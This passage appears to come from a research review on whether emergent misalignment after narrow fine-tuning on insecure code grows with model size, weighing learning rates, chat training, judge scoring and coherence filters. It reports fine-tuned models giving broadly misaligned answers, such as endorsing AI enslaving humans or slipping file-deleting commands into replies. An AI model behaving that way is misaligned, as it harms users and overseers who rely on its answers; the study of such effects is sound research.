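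The derivation is heavily simplified, assuming a single trainable layer, one training example and an optimizer simpler than Adam. Chen and colleagues confirmed the predictions about rank in experiments, but the prediction about width is harder to test because nobody can widen a pretrained model while keeping everything else the same. *LoRA+* (2024), an earlier analysis of very wide models, argues that learning is efficient only if updates to both $A$ and $B$ contribute to the change in output. It proposes a higher learning rate for $B$ than for $A$, so a single rate may not suit every weight even within one adapter.

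Larger models also have more layers. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained the last few layers of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, without adapters, and then gradually included more. The best learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the number of trained layers when the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, but only in inverse proportion to its square root with 16-bit numbers, because rounding then erases many of the small updates. If the 32-bit rule also held between models, a model with 64 layers would need a rate 2.3 times lower than one with 28.

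### One rate for every size, or a rate for each model

If the theory is right, using one learning rate for all models makes larger models change more in each step, which could exaggerate how broadly they generalize. Setting a rate for each model is meant to avoid this, but it makes the learning rate another condition that varies with size.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the best rate at each size in several steps.

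1. They chose six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion, and used the same four customer datasets as in their experiments on longer training.
2. They trained each model on each dataset for one epoch, using rank-64 adapters with $\alpha = 32$. They tried five learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.003, each about three times the one before, with four batch sizes. They also ran a smaller set of tests with full fine-tuning.
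3. They discarded runs that did not improve on the original model's validation loss.
4. They fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's width. Since the best rate in any single group of runs is noisy, they judged each candidate formula by the validation loss its predicted rates would have produced.
5. They tested the formula on the family they had not used to fit it and on mixture-of-experts models.

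The best adapter learning rate was about 0.001 at every size. Using 0.001 for every model raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each model separately. It was also the best of the tested rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size.

This result seems to contradict the theory, but the test may have been too coarse to tell. Width grows from 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B to 5,120 in Qwen3-32B, so the theory predicts that the best rate falls by a factor of only 1.6 between them, while the tested rates were a factor of three apart. The highest rate a model can tolerate does seem to fall with size, even if the best rate barely changes. All 38 discarded runs used the highest adapter rate, 0.003, and they were concentrated among the largest models, with 16 from Llama-3.1-8B.

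Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* recommends a rate for each model:

$$\text{rate} = 0.00005 \times 10 \times \left(\frac{2000}{d}\right)^{P}$$

The factor of 10 applies only to adapters. The exponent $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. The table applies the formula to three widths and also shows the adapter's share of a square matrix.

| Width | Share of a rank-32 adapter | Recommended rate, Qwen | Recommended rate, Llama |
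|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 6.25% | 0.00053 | 0.00084 |
| 4,096 | 1.56% | 0.00047 | 0.00029 |
| 8,192 | 0.78% | 0.00045 | 0.00017 |

Across these widths, the recommended rate falls by only 15% for Qwen but by about 80% for Llama. The theoretical prediction for adapters lies between the two. Since the decrease differs between families, something about the models besides width, perhaps their pretraining, must also affect the best rate. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same width, so the formula gives them the same rate, although Qwen3-32B has more than twice as many parameters.

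Schreiber and Goldstein set their rates with "established scaling heuristics", which they don't name. If they had used a formula like this one, Llama-3.1-70B, with a width of 8,192, would have trained at roughly a third of the rate of a Qwen model. That could partly explain why Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds and Llama-3.1-70B with only one. According to Thinking Machines' documentation for *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the function that calculates these rates, only the Llama and Qwen families have calibrated versions of the formula. The researchers would have needed another rule for the GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the largest gap in the trend.

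Learning rates calibrated on long runs may also work poorly for short ones. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapter's early updates have little effect. Thinking Machines found preliminary evidence that runs of under about 100 steps need a higher rate, around 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning instead of 10 times. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs fall in this range, at 43 steps.

Both calibrations choose the rate that gives the lowest loss, but loss often changes little between rates. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 09* lists test losses for a few settings on three large models. For the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super at rank 64, the loss was 0.4776 at a rate of 0.0004 and 0.4767 at 0.001. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base at rank 4, the same increase in rate raised the loss from 0.4826 to 0.4904. A researcher could justify either rate for Nemotron by its loss, but the two rates might not produce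 the same breadth of generalization.

### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

Schreiber and Goldstein directly tested how the learning rate affects breadth in GPT-4o. They had wanted to stop training early, as they did with the open models, but OpenAI's service returned only the final model. They then tried splitting the training data into small pieces and fine-tuning on one after another, but small pieces produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped past the point where misalignment appeared.

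They then trained GPT-4o once on the full dataset at 0.03 times the default learning rate. This run, which narrowed the model's insecure-secure gap to 0.56 points, removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

At the default learning rate, GPT-4o has a larger gap than every open model except DeepSeek-V3.1. At the reduced rate, its gap is smaller than the average of 0.67 for Qwen3-30B-Base, which has an estimated one-seventh as many parameters. Changing this one setting moved GPT-4o across most of the range that the size trend is supposed to explain, but barely changed its skill at the narrow task.

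Differences in training loss probably explain part of the effect, since a model trained at a much lower learning rate should fit the data less closely. The researchers could not check this because they had no access to GPT-4o's training loss.

The test does not show that differences in learning rate produced the size trend. The test used a rate about 33 times lower, while the rates in the table differ by at most a factor of 5, which might have a much smaller effect. The researchers also tried only one reduced rate, so it is unclear whether misalignment falls gradually with the rate or drops sharply at some point. If it drops sharply, even a modest difference in rate could determine whether a model counts as misaligned. Researchers could find out by training the open models at several rates each, as O'Neill and colleagues did, and measuring the insecure-secure gap as well as the loss.

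## How much of the difference comes from chat training?

Researchers choose the adapter rank and learning rate for narrow fine-tuning, but the chat models they start from have already had instruction and safety training from their developers. That training shapes how a model answers ordinary questions, so it could also affect how broadly the model generalizes from fine-tuning on insecure code. If developers train their large models differently from their small ones, some of the difference between them may come from chat training rather than size.

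### Why chat training varies with size

Alibaba used two chat-training procedures for its Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest models went through four stages. Alibaba trained them first on worked examples of reasoning, then on problems with checkable answers, and then to respond with or without visible reasoning. Finally, it rewarded good answers on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and matching human preferences.

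The dense models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-30B-A3B were trained by distillation. They were trained first on larger models' answers, then to match the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B.

The cleanest early comparison, between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B after training on medical advice, is confounded because Qwen3-32B went through the four stages of chat training and Qwen3-8B was distilled. The same confound may affect the Qwen3 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, unless those were later releases with different chat training.

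Meta varied the training data instead. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measured how often a model's answers broke the safety policy and how often it refused a harmless request. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe, so Meta used different mixtures for different sizes.

Models of different sizes can differ in safety even after the same training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) gave three Qwen3 base models the same extra safety training, then fine-tuned them on general data without safety examples. Attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded 11.2% of the time with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.6% with the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model.

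A developer's choice to distill only its small models confounds comparisons between model sizes. But if a larger model becomes safer than a smaller one from the same safety training, that difference in safety is a mediator, since it results from size. A study of the total effect of size should therefore use the same training recipe for every model, without controlling for how safe each model becomes.

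### Base and chat versions compared

Comparing base models with chat models of the same size and family shows what chat training changes. Schreiber and Goldstein tested four such pairs on insecure code. The pairs match exactly except for the larger Llama models, where the chat model is from a later release (3.3 instead of 3.1).

| Pair | Parameters (billions) | Base model's gap, first and second seed | Chat model's gap, first and second seed |
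|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 1.34, 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 |
| Llama 70B | 70 | 0.99, 2.06 | 0.33, −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07, missing | 0.22, 0.18 |

Chat training changed the insecure-secure gap in different directions in different model families. The DeepSeek chat model had a much larger gap than its base model with both seeds, while the Llama 70B chat model had a smaller gap than its base model with both. The Qwen3 chat model's gap was also smaller, but by only 0.05 with the first seed, and the base model's two runs differed by 0.66. Neither small Llama model showed a clear effect.

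Chat training also seems to change how the gap grows with model size. Among the four base models, the average gap rose steadily, from 0.07 at 8 billion parameters to 0.67 at 30 billion, 1.53 at 70 billion and 1.82 at 671 billion. None of the six chat models with 120 billion parameters or fewer averaged more than 0.3, while the three larger ones (counting GPT-4o at its estimated size) averaged between 1.1 and 3.7. So the threshold of around 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein propose appears mainly among chat models. Perhaps chat training limits the gap in medium-sized models but not in the largest.

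But four base models are very few. If size had no effect, they would still fall into this order one time in 24.

The base results are also less precise than they look. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a gap of 1.34 with a p-value of 0.205 implies a standard error of about one point. The standard deviation of scores between 0 and 10 can't be much above 5, so at least one of the two versions (secure or insecure) must have had fewer than 50 scored answers, out of a possible 720. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard error is about 0.2, which fits several hundred answers. Schreiber and Goldstein left out answers that the judge marked as code, which probably explains most of the missing ones, since a base model fine-tuned only on code may continue any unfinished sentence with more code.

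### Misalignment without chat training

Betley and colleagues ran into the same problem with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model. After training on either secure or insecure code, it answered every question by writing code. They therefore placed each of their eight questions inside a small Python web application, so that the model would write its answer as part of the program.

They also had to separate misalignment from the insecure code the model had learned to write. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model might list harmless plans but include a command that deletes every file on a computer. A judge would call this misaligned, although the model is only repeating the behaviour it was trained on. The coherence filter, which drops confused answers before the misaligned share is calculated, normally requires a score of 50 out of 100. They raised this to 95 and checked by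 hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something beyond insecure code.

The base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and those trained on secure code did not, so chat training is not necessary for emergent misalignment. The researchers had considered that it might be, because a model that has learned detailed representations of good and bad assistant behaviour might use them to generalize more easily.

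The base models also gave more misaligned answers than their chat versions in the same web format. The Llama 70B pair shows the same pattern, but the DeepSeek pair does not. The pattern also agrees with the earlier evidence that models trained only to be helpful become more misaligned than models that also had safety training.

The rates themselves are less reliable. Betley and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers because an answer can be both insecure code and a misaligned statement, as with one web script that displays the message "join my cult". The web format also raised misalignment in the chat model compared with ordinary questions. Since the experiment has only one model size, it can't show whether chat training produces the size trend.

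### Does good alignment beforehand protect a model?

If chat training matters because it makes some models better aligned at the start, the alignment score before fine-tuning should predict the effect of fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher starting scores lost more alignment when trained on insecure code. The correlation between the starting score and the change was −0.60 (p = 0.002), and it was the same after controlling for model size. But the starting score did not predict the insecure-secure gap (r = −0.15, p = 0.50).

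The two results concern different quantities. Let $A_0$ be a model's score before fine-tuning, $S$ its score after training on secure code and $I$ its score after training on insecure code. The total loss splits into two parts:

$$A_0 - I = (A_0 - S) + (S - I)$$

A model's drop in alignment score after training on insecure code is the loss from training on any code plus the gap between its secure-code and insecure-code scores. Suppose one model starts at 9 and falls to 7 after secure code and 6 after insecure code, while another starts at 7 and falls to 6.5 and 5.5. The first loses 3 points after insecure code and the second loses 1.5, but both have a gap of 1. In this example, the better-aligned model loses more from code training in general, while the insecurity of the code lowers both scores by the same amount.

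Schreiber and Goldstein interpret their results this way in their list of limitations. The total is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to know how much alignment a model will lose, but studying how broadly insecure code generalizes requires the gap. Domingues and colleagues similarly note that if safety tests are run only after fine-tuning, a model's existing behaviour can be mistaken for real emergence.

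The correlation of −0.60 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the change is calculated from the starting score. A model that scores high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, whatever happens in between. Even if starting and final scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation between the starting score and the change would be about −0.71. The gap isn't calculated from the starting score, so it avoids this problem.

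However, the weak correlation with the gap does not rule out a real effect. The p-values appear to be based on 23 separate runs, and with that many runs a correlation of −0.15 is compatible with true values from about −0.53 to 0.28. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs include most models twice.

An experiment that deliberately varies starting alignment is more informative. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) pretrained four versions of a model on different mixtures of text about AI, which gave them different rates of misaligned behaviour. It then fine-tuned each version on three narrow harmful datasets. All four became broadly misaligned on every dataset, including the versions that were best aligned beforehand. Good starting alignment did not prevent the effect, although it might still reduce it.

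Some of what determines the outcome is already present before chat training. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of base and chat models as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From either model's activity, they could predict which questions the fine-tuned model would later answer badly. This result compares questions within a model, so it does not show why one model becomes more misaligned than another. But it fits the base-model results, in which much of the pattern exists without chat training.

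### Giving every model the same preparation

A similar confound affects ordinary benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that developers increasingly include material resembling test tasks in pretraining, such as multiple-choice questions. This differs from leaking the test questions themselves, but practice with the format still raises a model's score without adding to its knowledge.

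They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. To separate the effect of scale from that of newer training practices, they fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $C$ is the computation used in pretraining, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and $c_e$ is the point where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation.

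To correct for this, they fine-tuned every model on the same large set of task examples before testing it. For MMLU, the set was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems, repeated three times. They checked the method on the older models alone by fine-tuning some of them to create an artificial advantage, then fine-tuning all of them on the full set of examples.

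| Advantage, in percentage points | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra task training over those without | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |

The advantage nearly vanished in both cases. The preparation also made all three model families follow similar trends. Before it, the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2.

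Without practice examples, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about the size of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model. After 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at about the size of the 410-million-parameter model, which is about 17 times smaller. A size threshold can therefore depend heavily on what models practised beforehand, and the apparent threshold for emergent misalignment at 200 billion parameters may have a similar cause.

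Parameter count was also a poor measure of scale. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B because the smaller model was trained on many more tokens, and training the two took similar amounts of computation.

### Could this work for breadth?

The remedy is harder to apply to breadth because breadth is a side effect of training. On MMLU, researchers want each model to do as well as possible, so extra practice helps them measure what it can do. But if they gave models practice at being broadly misaligned, they couldn't measure how broadly the models generalize from narrow fine-tuning, because the practice would teach broad misalignment directly.

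The equal preparation would have to be something else, such as the same chat training for every base model. It would also need to come before the narrow fine-tuning, because equalizing the models afterwards would hide much of the effect under study. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but it still gave many misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the system prompt was about coding.

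A researcher could take base models of several sizes from one family, train each on the same conversations until it answers in ordinary prose, and then fine-tune separate copies on secure and insecure code. This would remove differences between the models such as distillation, and keep the base models from answering every question in code.

But it is hard to decide how much preparation to give the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could train until the differences disappeared, while the Qwen3 models in *Safety Mid-Training* still differed in safety after identical training. Including many safety examples in the conversations might also suppress misalignment at every size and hide a real trend. Conversations that teach the format without safety examples would reduce that risk, but the prepared models would then be less like the chat models people use.

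Equal chat training would also leave differences from pretraining, and these can matter. Askin and colleagues controlled every stage by training models from scratch on invented tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. They pretrained the models for 15,000 steps, trained them on the aligned versions for 3,000 steps, and then trained them on the misaligned version of a single task for 8 steps. They varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned version from 32.5% to 100%.

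For an easy task, more exposure made little difference to how broadly the misaligned behaviour spread. For a hard task, it led to broader spread, even after adjustment for how strongly the model had learned the behaviour in the domain it was trained on. If the same holds for real language models, two base models could respond differently to insecure code because one had read more text about deception or sabotage, regardless of their sizes. Running such a pipeline in full at several model sizes would equalize pretraining as well as chat training, but the cost would limit it to models far smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment.

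## Does the test measure breadth or general competence?

Even if every model had the same pretraining and chat training, larger models would still be better at many tasks. A small model could learn the narrow data as well as a large one and still score lower on a breadth test because it can't do what the test requires. In tests of misalignment, weak ability can raise or lower the score, because a confused or ignorant answer may look harmful or be excluded from the count.

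### Learning a description and acting on it

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can behave like a chatbot when the chatbot's description appears only in the model's training data. This is called out-of-context reasoning. They used four base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and two from Meta's first LLaMA family.

1. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, for example, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code.
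2. They asked ChatGPT to rephrase the description of each chatbot in 300 ways.
3. They added three more chatbots, with 300 descriptions and 50 worked examples each, to show the models that descriptions predict behaviour. The seven tested chatbots had no worked examples.
4. They fine-tuned each model on all 3,150 documents for one epoch and repeated this with three random seeds.
5. They gave each model 100 test questions per chatbot. The prompt named the chatbot but not its task, so a model had to remember that Pangolin speaks German and then reply in German.

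The largest GPT-3 model scored 2% before fine-tuning. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it scored at most 6%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the grading. Training on paraphrases without worked examples raised its score to 17%. The table shows the accuracy of all six models after training on both paraphrases and worked examples.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Antonym | Calling code | Sentiment | Extract a name | Answer in German | Answer wrongly | Average |
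|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (175 billion parameters) | 100% | 70% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| GPT-3 curie (6.7 billion) | 90% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-3 babbage (smaller) | 80% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 60% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| LLaMA 13B | 98% | 31% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
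| LLaMA 7B | 76% | 51% | 0% | 15% | 2% | 9% | 1% | 22% |

Accuracy rises with size in the GPT-3 family, from 10% to 37%. But nearly three quarters of the largest model's lead over the smallest comes from two tasks, antonyms and calling codes, which both require knowledge from pretraining. A model that has fully learned the description of Aardvark will still fail if it doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe. The smallest models got most of their points from the chatbot that gives the same sentence as every reply, a task that requires no skill beyond following the description.

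The researchers report that accuracy improves with size in both families, but the two LLaMA models differ by only about one point here. Their batch size was 512 or 1,024, depending on the number of processors, so the two models may also have trained for different numbers of steps.

The wording of the test prompt also mattered. The largest GPT-3 model scored highest in all seven formats, but its accuracy ranged from 5% to 42%, and its lead over the 6.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 4 to 22 points. A study that used only one format could therefore report a large or very small effect of model size, depending on the format.

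### Two controls for ordinary ability

Berglund and colleagues checked whether the small models had failed to learn the descriptions. They asked each model what a chatbot does, using 50 prompts absent from the training data, and checked the answers for the right keywords. With enough training data, even the smallest models reached the best possible performance. The small models could state the facts but were worse at acting on them.

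The second control tested whether the models could do the tasks at all. The researchers put the task description directly in the prompt, such as an instruction to answer in German. Because base models aren't trained to follow instructions, they first showed each model a few worked examples of other tasks. The models didn't need to remember their training data, so this measures ordinary ability. The smaller models were worse at this too.

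In Berglund and colleagues' plot of the results from this control, every model did better with the description in the prompt than without it, and the gap was wider for the 175-billion-parameter model than for the 6.7-billion one. Accuracy without the description rose from 29% to 37% between these two models, so accuracy with it must have risen by more than 8 points. The larger model's gain in ordinary ability is therefore big enough to account for its better score on the breadth test.

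That doesn't prove that ordinary ability explains the whole trend, since a model could gain ability without becoming better at using what it learned in training. Dividing accuracy without the description by accuracy with it can separate the two, because the ratio is roughly the share of a model's ability that remains when it has to rely on memory. If larger models generalized more broadly for reasons other than ability, this ratio should rise with size. The researchers found no consistent pattern in it, though they describe their experiments as noisy.

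They also repeated the test with other tasks, keeping only those that the 6.7-billion-parameter model could do well when the description was in the prompt. Accuracy again rose with model size. The trend is therefore less likely to depend on tasks that only the largest model can do, but the two smallest models may still have been unable to do these tasks.

A harder version of the test required a model to combine facts from two documents. One named the company that made a chatbot, the other described what the chatbot does, and the prompt mentioned only the company. LLaMA 13B had the best average score, 9%, which was higher than that of the GPT-3 model with 13 times as many parameters. Most scores were close to zero, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size.

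The same problem affects *Connecting the Dots*, where GPT-4 may have outperformed GPT-3.5 because it was better at applying a coin's bias, not at learning it. Berglund and colleagues' two controls take few resources, and together they show whether a small model failed to learn the training data, can't do the test task, or can't connect the two.

### How judges score misalignment

Misalignment tests also mix up breadth with general competence because of how researchers score the answers, even though a model needs little ability to say that AIs should enslave humans.

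Betley and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge and prompt it twice for each answer, once to rate how well the answer fits human values and once to rate how coherent it is, both from 0 to 100. They calculate each score as the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 60% to a rating of 20 and 40% to a rating of 40, the answer scores 28.

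An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. With the coherence filter at its usual cut-off of 50, the misalignment rate is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{answers with alignment} < 30 \text{ and coherence} \geq 50}{\text{answers with coherence} \geq 50}$$

The filter is there because a judge may give incoherent text a low alignment score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that without the filter, the measured rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent, even if it had not become more harmful.

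The filter does not remove fluent answers that are wrong because the model lacks knowledge. For example, if a user asks whether it is safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical socket, a model may say yes because it has become malicious or because it lacks knowledge of how sockets work. The judge will probably count the answer as misaligned in both cases, since it is dangerous and easy to understand. Small models have less knowledge, so these errors can make them look more misaligned than they are.

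Betley and colleagues' coherence prompt is also ambiguous about false statements. Under the prompt, a score of 100 means the answer contains no hallucinations (invented facts), but a completely incorrect answer can still score 100. Depending on which instruction the judge follows, the filter could drop many of a small model's false answers or keep them all.

Domingues and colleagues address this by testing each model's ability separately. The models answer science questions, solve grade-school maths problems and follow simple instructions before and after fine-tuning, and all three tests can be scored without a judge. If a model loses more than 5 percentage points on average and also becomes more misaligned, they flag the result as possibly confounded. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misaligned behaviour of the eight models, so part of that rise may be lost ability.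 Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9 points but had only a moderate rise, so lost ability doesn't automatically produce a high misalignment score.

Their benchmark still depends partly on knowledge. For four of its eight behaviours, including deception and hallucination, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer or a known fact. The researchers acknowledge that a model may answer wrongly because it lacks knowledge, not because its behaviour has changed, and that their ability tests make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

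### What the coherence filter does to a size comparison

Dropping incoherent answers can bias the comparison if they aren't a random sample. Fine-tuning may make a small model incoherent more often than a large one, and the questions it answers incoherently may not be typical. In the invented example below, two models each give 1,000 answers.

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 950 | 600 |
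| Incoherent answers, dropped | 50 | 400 |
| Coherent and misaligned | 190 | 90 |
| Misaligned share of coherent answers | 20% | 15% |
| Misaligned share of all answers | 19% | 9% |

With the standard filter, the large model's rate is 5 points higher than the small model's. The true rates depend on what the dropped answers would have been if the models had written them coherently. If all of them would have been harmless, the true rates are 19% for the large model and 9% for the small one, so the filter has made the small model look worse than it is and halved the effect of size. If half of them would have been misaligned, the rates are 21.5% (215 of 1,000) for the large model and 29% (290 of 1,000) for the small one, so the filter has hidden that the small model is more misaligned.

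*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* counts every answer in the denominator, but this doesn't solve the problem because it treats every incoherent answer as harmless. The choice of denominator can matter a lot. For Drake and Eberstadt's rank-64 adapter, the misaligned share was more than twice as high among coherent prose answers as among all answers.

Giving the range of possible rates would be more informative. The lowest possible rate assumes that none of the dropped answers would have been misaligned, and the highest assumes that all of them would. In the example, this gives 19–24% for the large model and 9–49% for the small one. The ranges overlap, so the data can't show which model is more misaligned.

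Domingues and colleagues found differences in coherence that could have this effect. The share of coherent answers, averaged over 13 fine-tuning datasets, fell by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B but by only 12.9 points in Qwen3-32B. They warn that when coherence drops this much, the remaining answers may be a skewed sample. Their benchmark showed no clear relationship between model size and the overall rise in misaligned behaviour, but it covers only eight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and one training run for each combination of model and dataset.

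There is some evidence that incoherent and misaligned answers go together. Betley and colleagues discuss a study in which models trained on incorrect human-written answers became broadly misaligned, and their misalignment correlated strongly with incoherence. If the two do go together, dropping incoherent answers would also remove many misaligned ones, and would lower the measured misalignment rate most in the models that became least coherent.

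Some studies also drop answers written as code, which leaves few answers to score from a model that often answers in code. *Conditional misalignment* uses a third judge to find these answers and removes them before applying the other cut-offs.

### Judge prompts and cut-offs

In *Position*, a paper on weak evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of answers in several ways. They changed the version of the judge model, how they combined its scores, and whether an answer exactly on the cut-off counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A threefold difference in rate between a small model in one study and a large model in another could therefore come entirely from the scoring.

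The rule about exact ties could matter because a judge that gives a single score probably gives round numbers such as 30 more often, which could put many answers exactly on the threshold. Betley and colleagues' weighted averages should rarely equal exactly 30, so their method is less sensitive to this rule.

Gupta and colleagues also criticize the wording that many studies have copied from the original judge prompt. The prompt includes the phrase "I am worried it might be harmful" before the answer and ends by stressing that the researchers don't want to miss any harmful cases. This may push the judge towards lower alignment scores. If it lowered the scores of all answers equally, misalignment rates would rise but the ranking of models would mostly stay the same. But clearly harmless answers would probably stay above the cut-off, while vague or clumsy ones could fall below it, so the misalignment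 rate could rise more for models that write more vague answers.

In the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on their paper and their replies, Betley and colleagues describe testing their judge on a large open model. They gave the model system prompts asking it to be either evil or helpful, honest and harmless, and the judge could tell the two apart. They also checked ratings by hand and broadly agreed with them, apart from some failures. This shows that the judge works on clear cases from one fluent model, but not that it is equally accurate on the muddled answers of a small model just fine-tuned on code.

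The cut-off may matter less than the choice of judge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether a further round of training reduces misalignment, using 509,453 scored answers. It tried five alignment cut-offs between 20 and 40, and the direction of the effect stayed the same in more than 96% of comparisons at each one. These comparisons follow one model before and after training. A size trend compares different models, whose scores may cluster at different points, so the cut-off could matter more there. Researchers can recalculate the rates at several cut-offs without running the judge again, so any study of size could include this check.

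Small models also need their own baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular tastes in art and the other about excrement. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after the first and 4.5% after the second. A 5% rate after training on insecure code may therefore not be caused by the code being insecure, which is a reason to use the gap between insecure-code and secure-code training instead of the raw rate.

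### Which questions, and how long?

The best-known figure for emergent misalignment, 20% for GPT-4o, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. They also wrote and pre-registered 48 questions, fixing the list before testing the models on it. They wanted to show that the effect was not confined to questions they had used while building the dataset.

The effect persisted on the pre-registered questions, but it was much weaker. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee noted that the rates fell to around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o, and asked for a larger test. Betley and colleagues replied that they aimed to show that emergent misalignment exists, and that its exact size matters less because it varies with the model and the prompt.

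This is a reasonable defence of their main claim, but a comparison across model sizes depends on the exact rates. With 48 questions, a model could reach 3% by giving misaligned answers to one question every time and to another about half the time, which is hardly broad misalignment. If most of the smaller models score near zero, the test can't show whether they differ from one another.

The choice of questions can also favour a particular model. Suppose a team tries many questions on GPT-4o and keeps those that produce the most striking answers. Other models will then tend to score lower on the test even if they have changed just as much, because their misalignment may show up on different questions. To compare model sizes, researchers should therefore use questions they chose without looking at any model's answers.

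Betley and colleagues' reply contains evidence that the ranking of models can stay the same when the questions change. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o on the 48 pre-registered questions, as it had on the original eight.

Domingues and colleagues gave the eight questions and the full set of 56 to all 104 of their fine-tuned models and compared the results with their own benchmark of 3,202 items. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.84 for the eight questions and 0.90 for all 56, so even the short test is a fair guide to how much a model has changed overall.

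The short test is a worse guide to what has changed. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, but they had become more discriminatory, by an average of 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible score. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Two models of different sizes could therefore get the same score on the short test despite having generalized differently.

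The length of the questions also matters. Most of the evidence comes from research on interleaving, which mixes harmless examples into the harmful training data to prevent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that adding more harmless data always reduced misalignment on general questions, but ordinary interleaving also made the answers less coherent. Other researchers disagreed about whether interleaving works.

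*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, investigated the disagreement using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement came from the test, whose standard questions are short. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment in models of both sizes. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement.

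There are reasons to expect longer prompts to change the rates by different amounts in small and large models, which would change the gap between them. A small model may lose track of a long prompt and give a confused answer, which the coherence filter would remove. A long prompt also gives the model more context that is unlike its training data, and larger models may make more use of that context. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same questions in short and long versions and recording the share of dropped answers for each version.

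## Does the trend hold within a single model family?

Researchers can control the training recipe, the loss and the test, but they can't make two existing models differ only in size. Models from different developers also differ in pretraining text, chat training and architecture. A model family is a set of models that one developer released together and trained in much the same way, so comparing several sizes within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of size.

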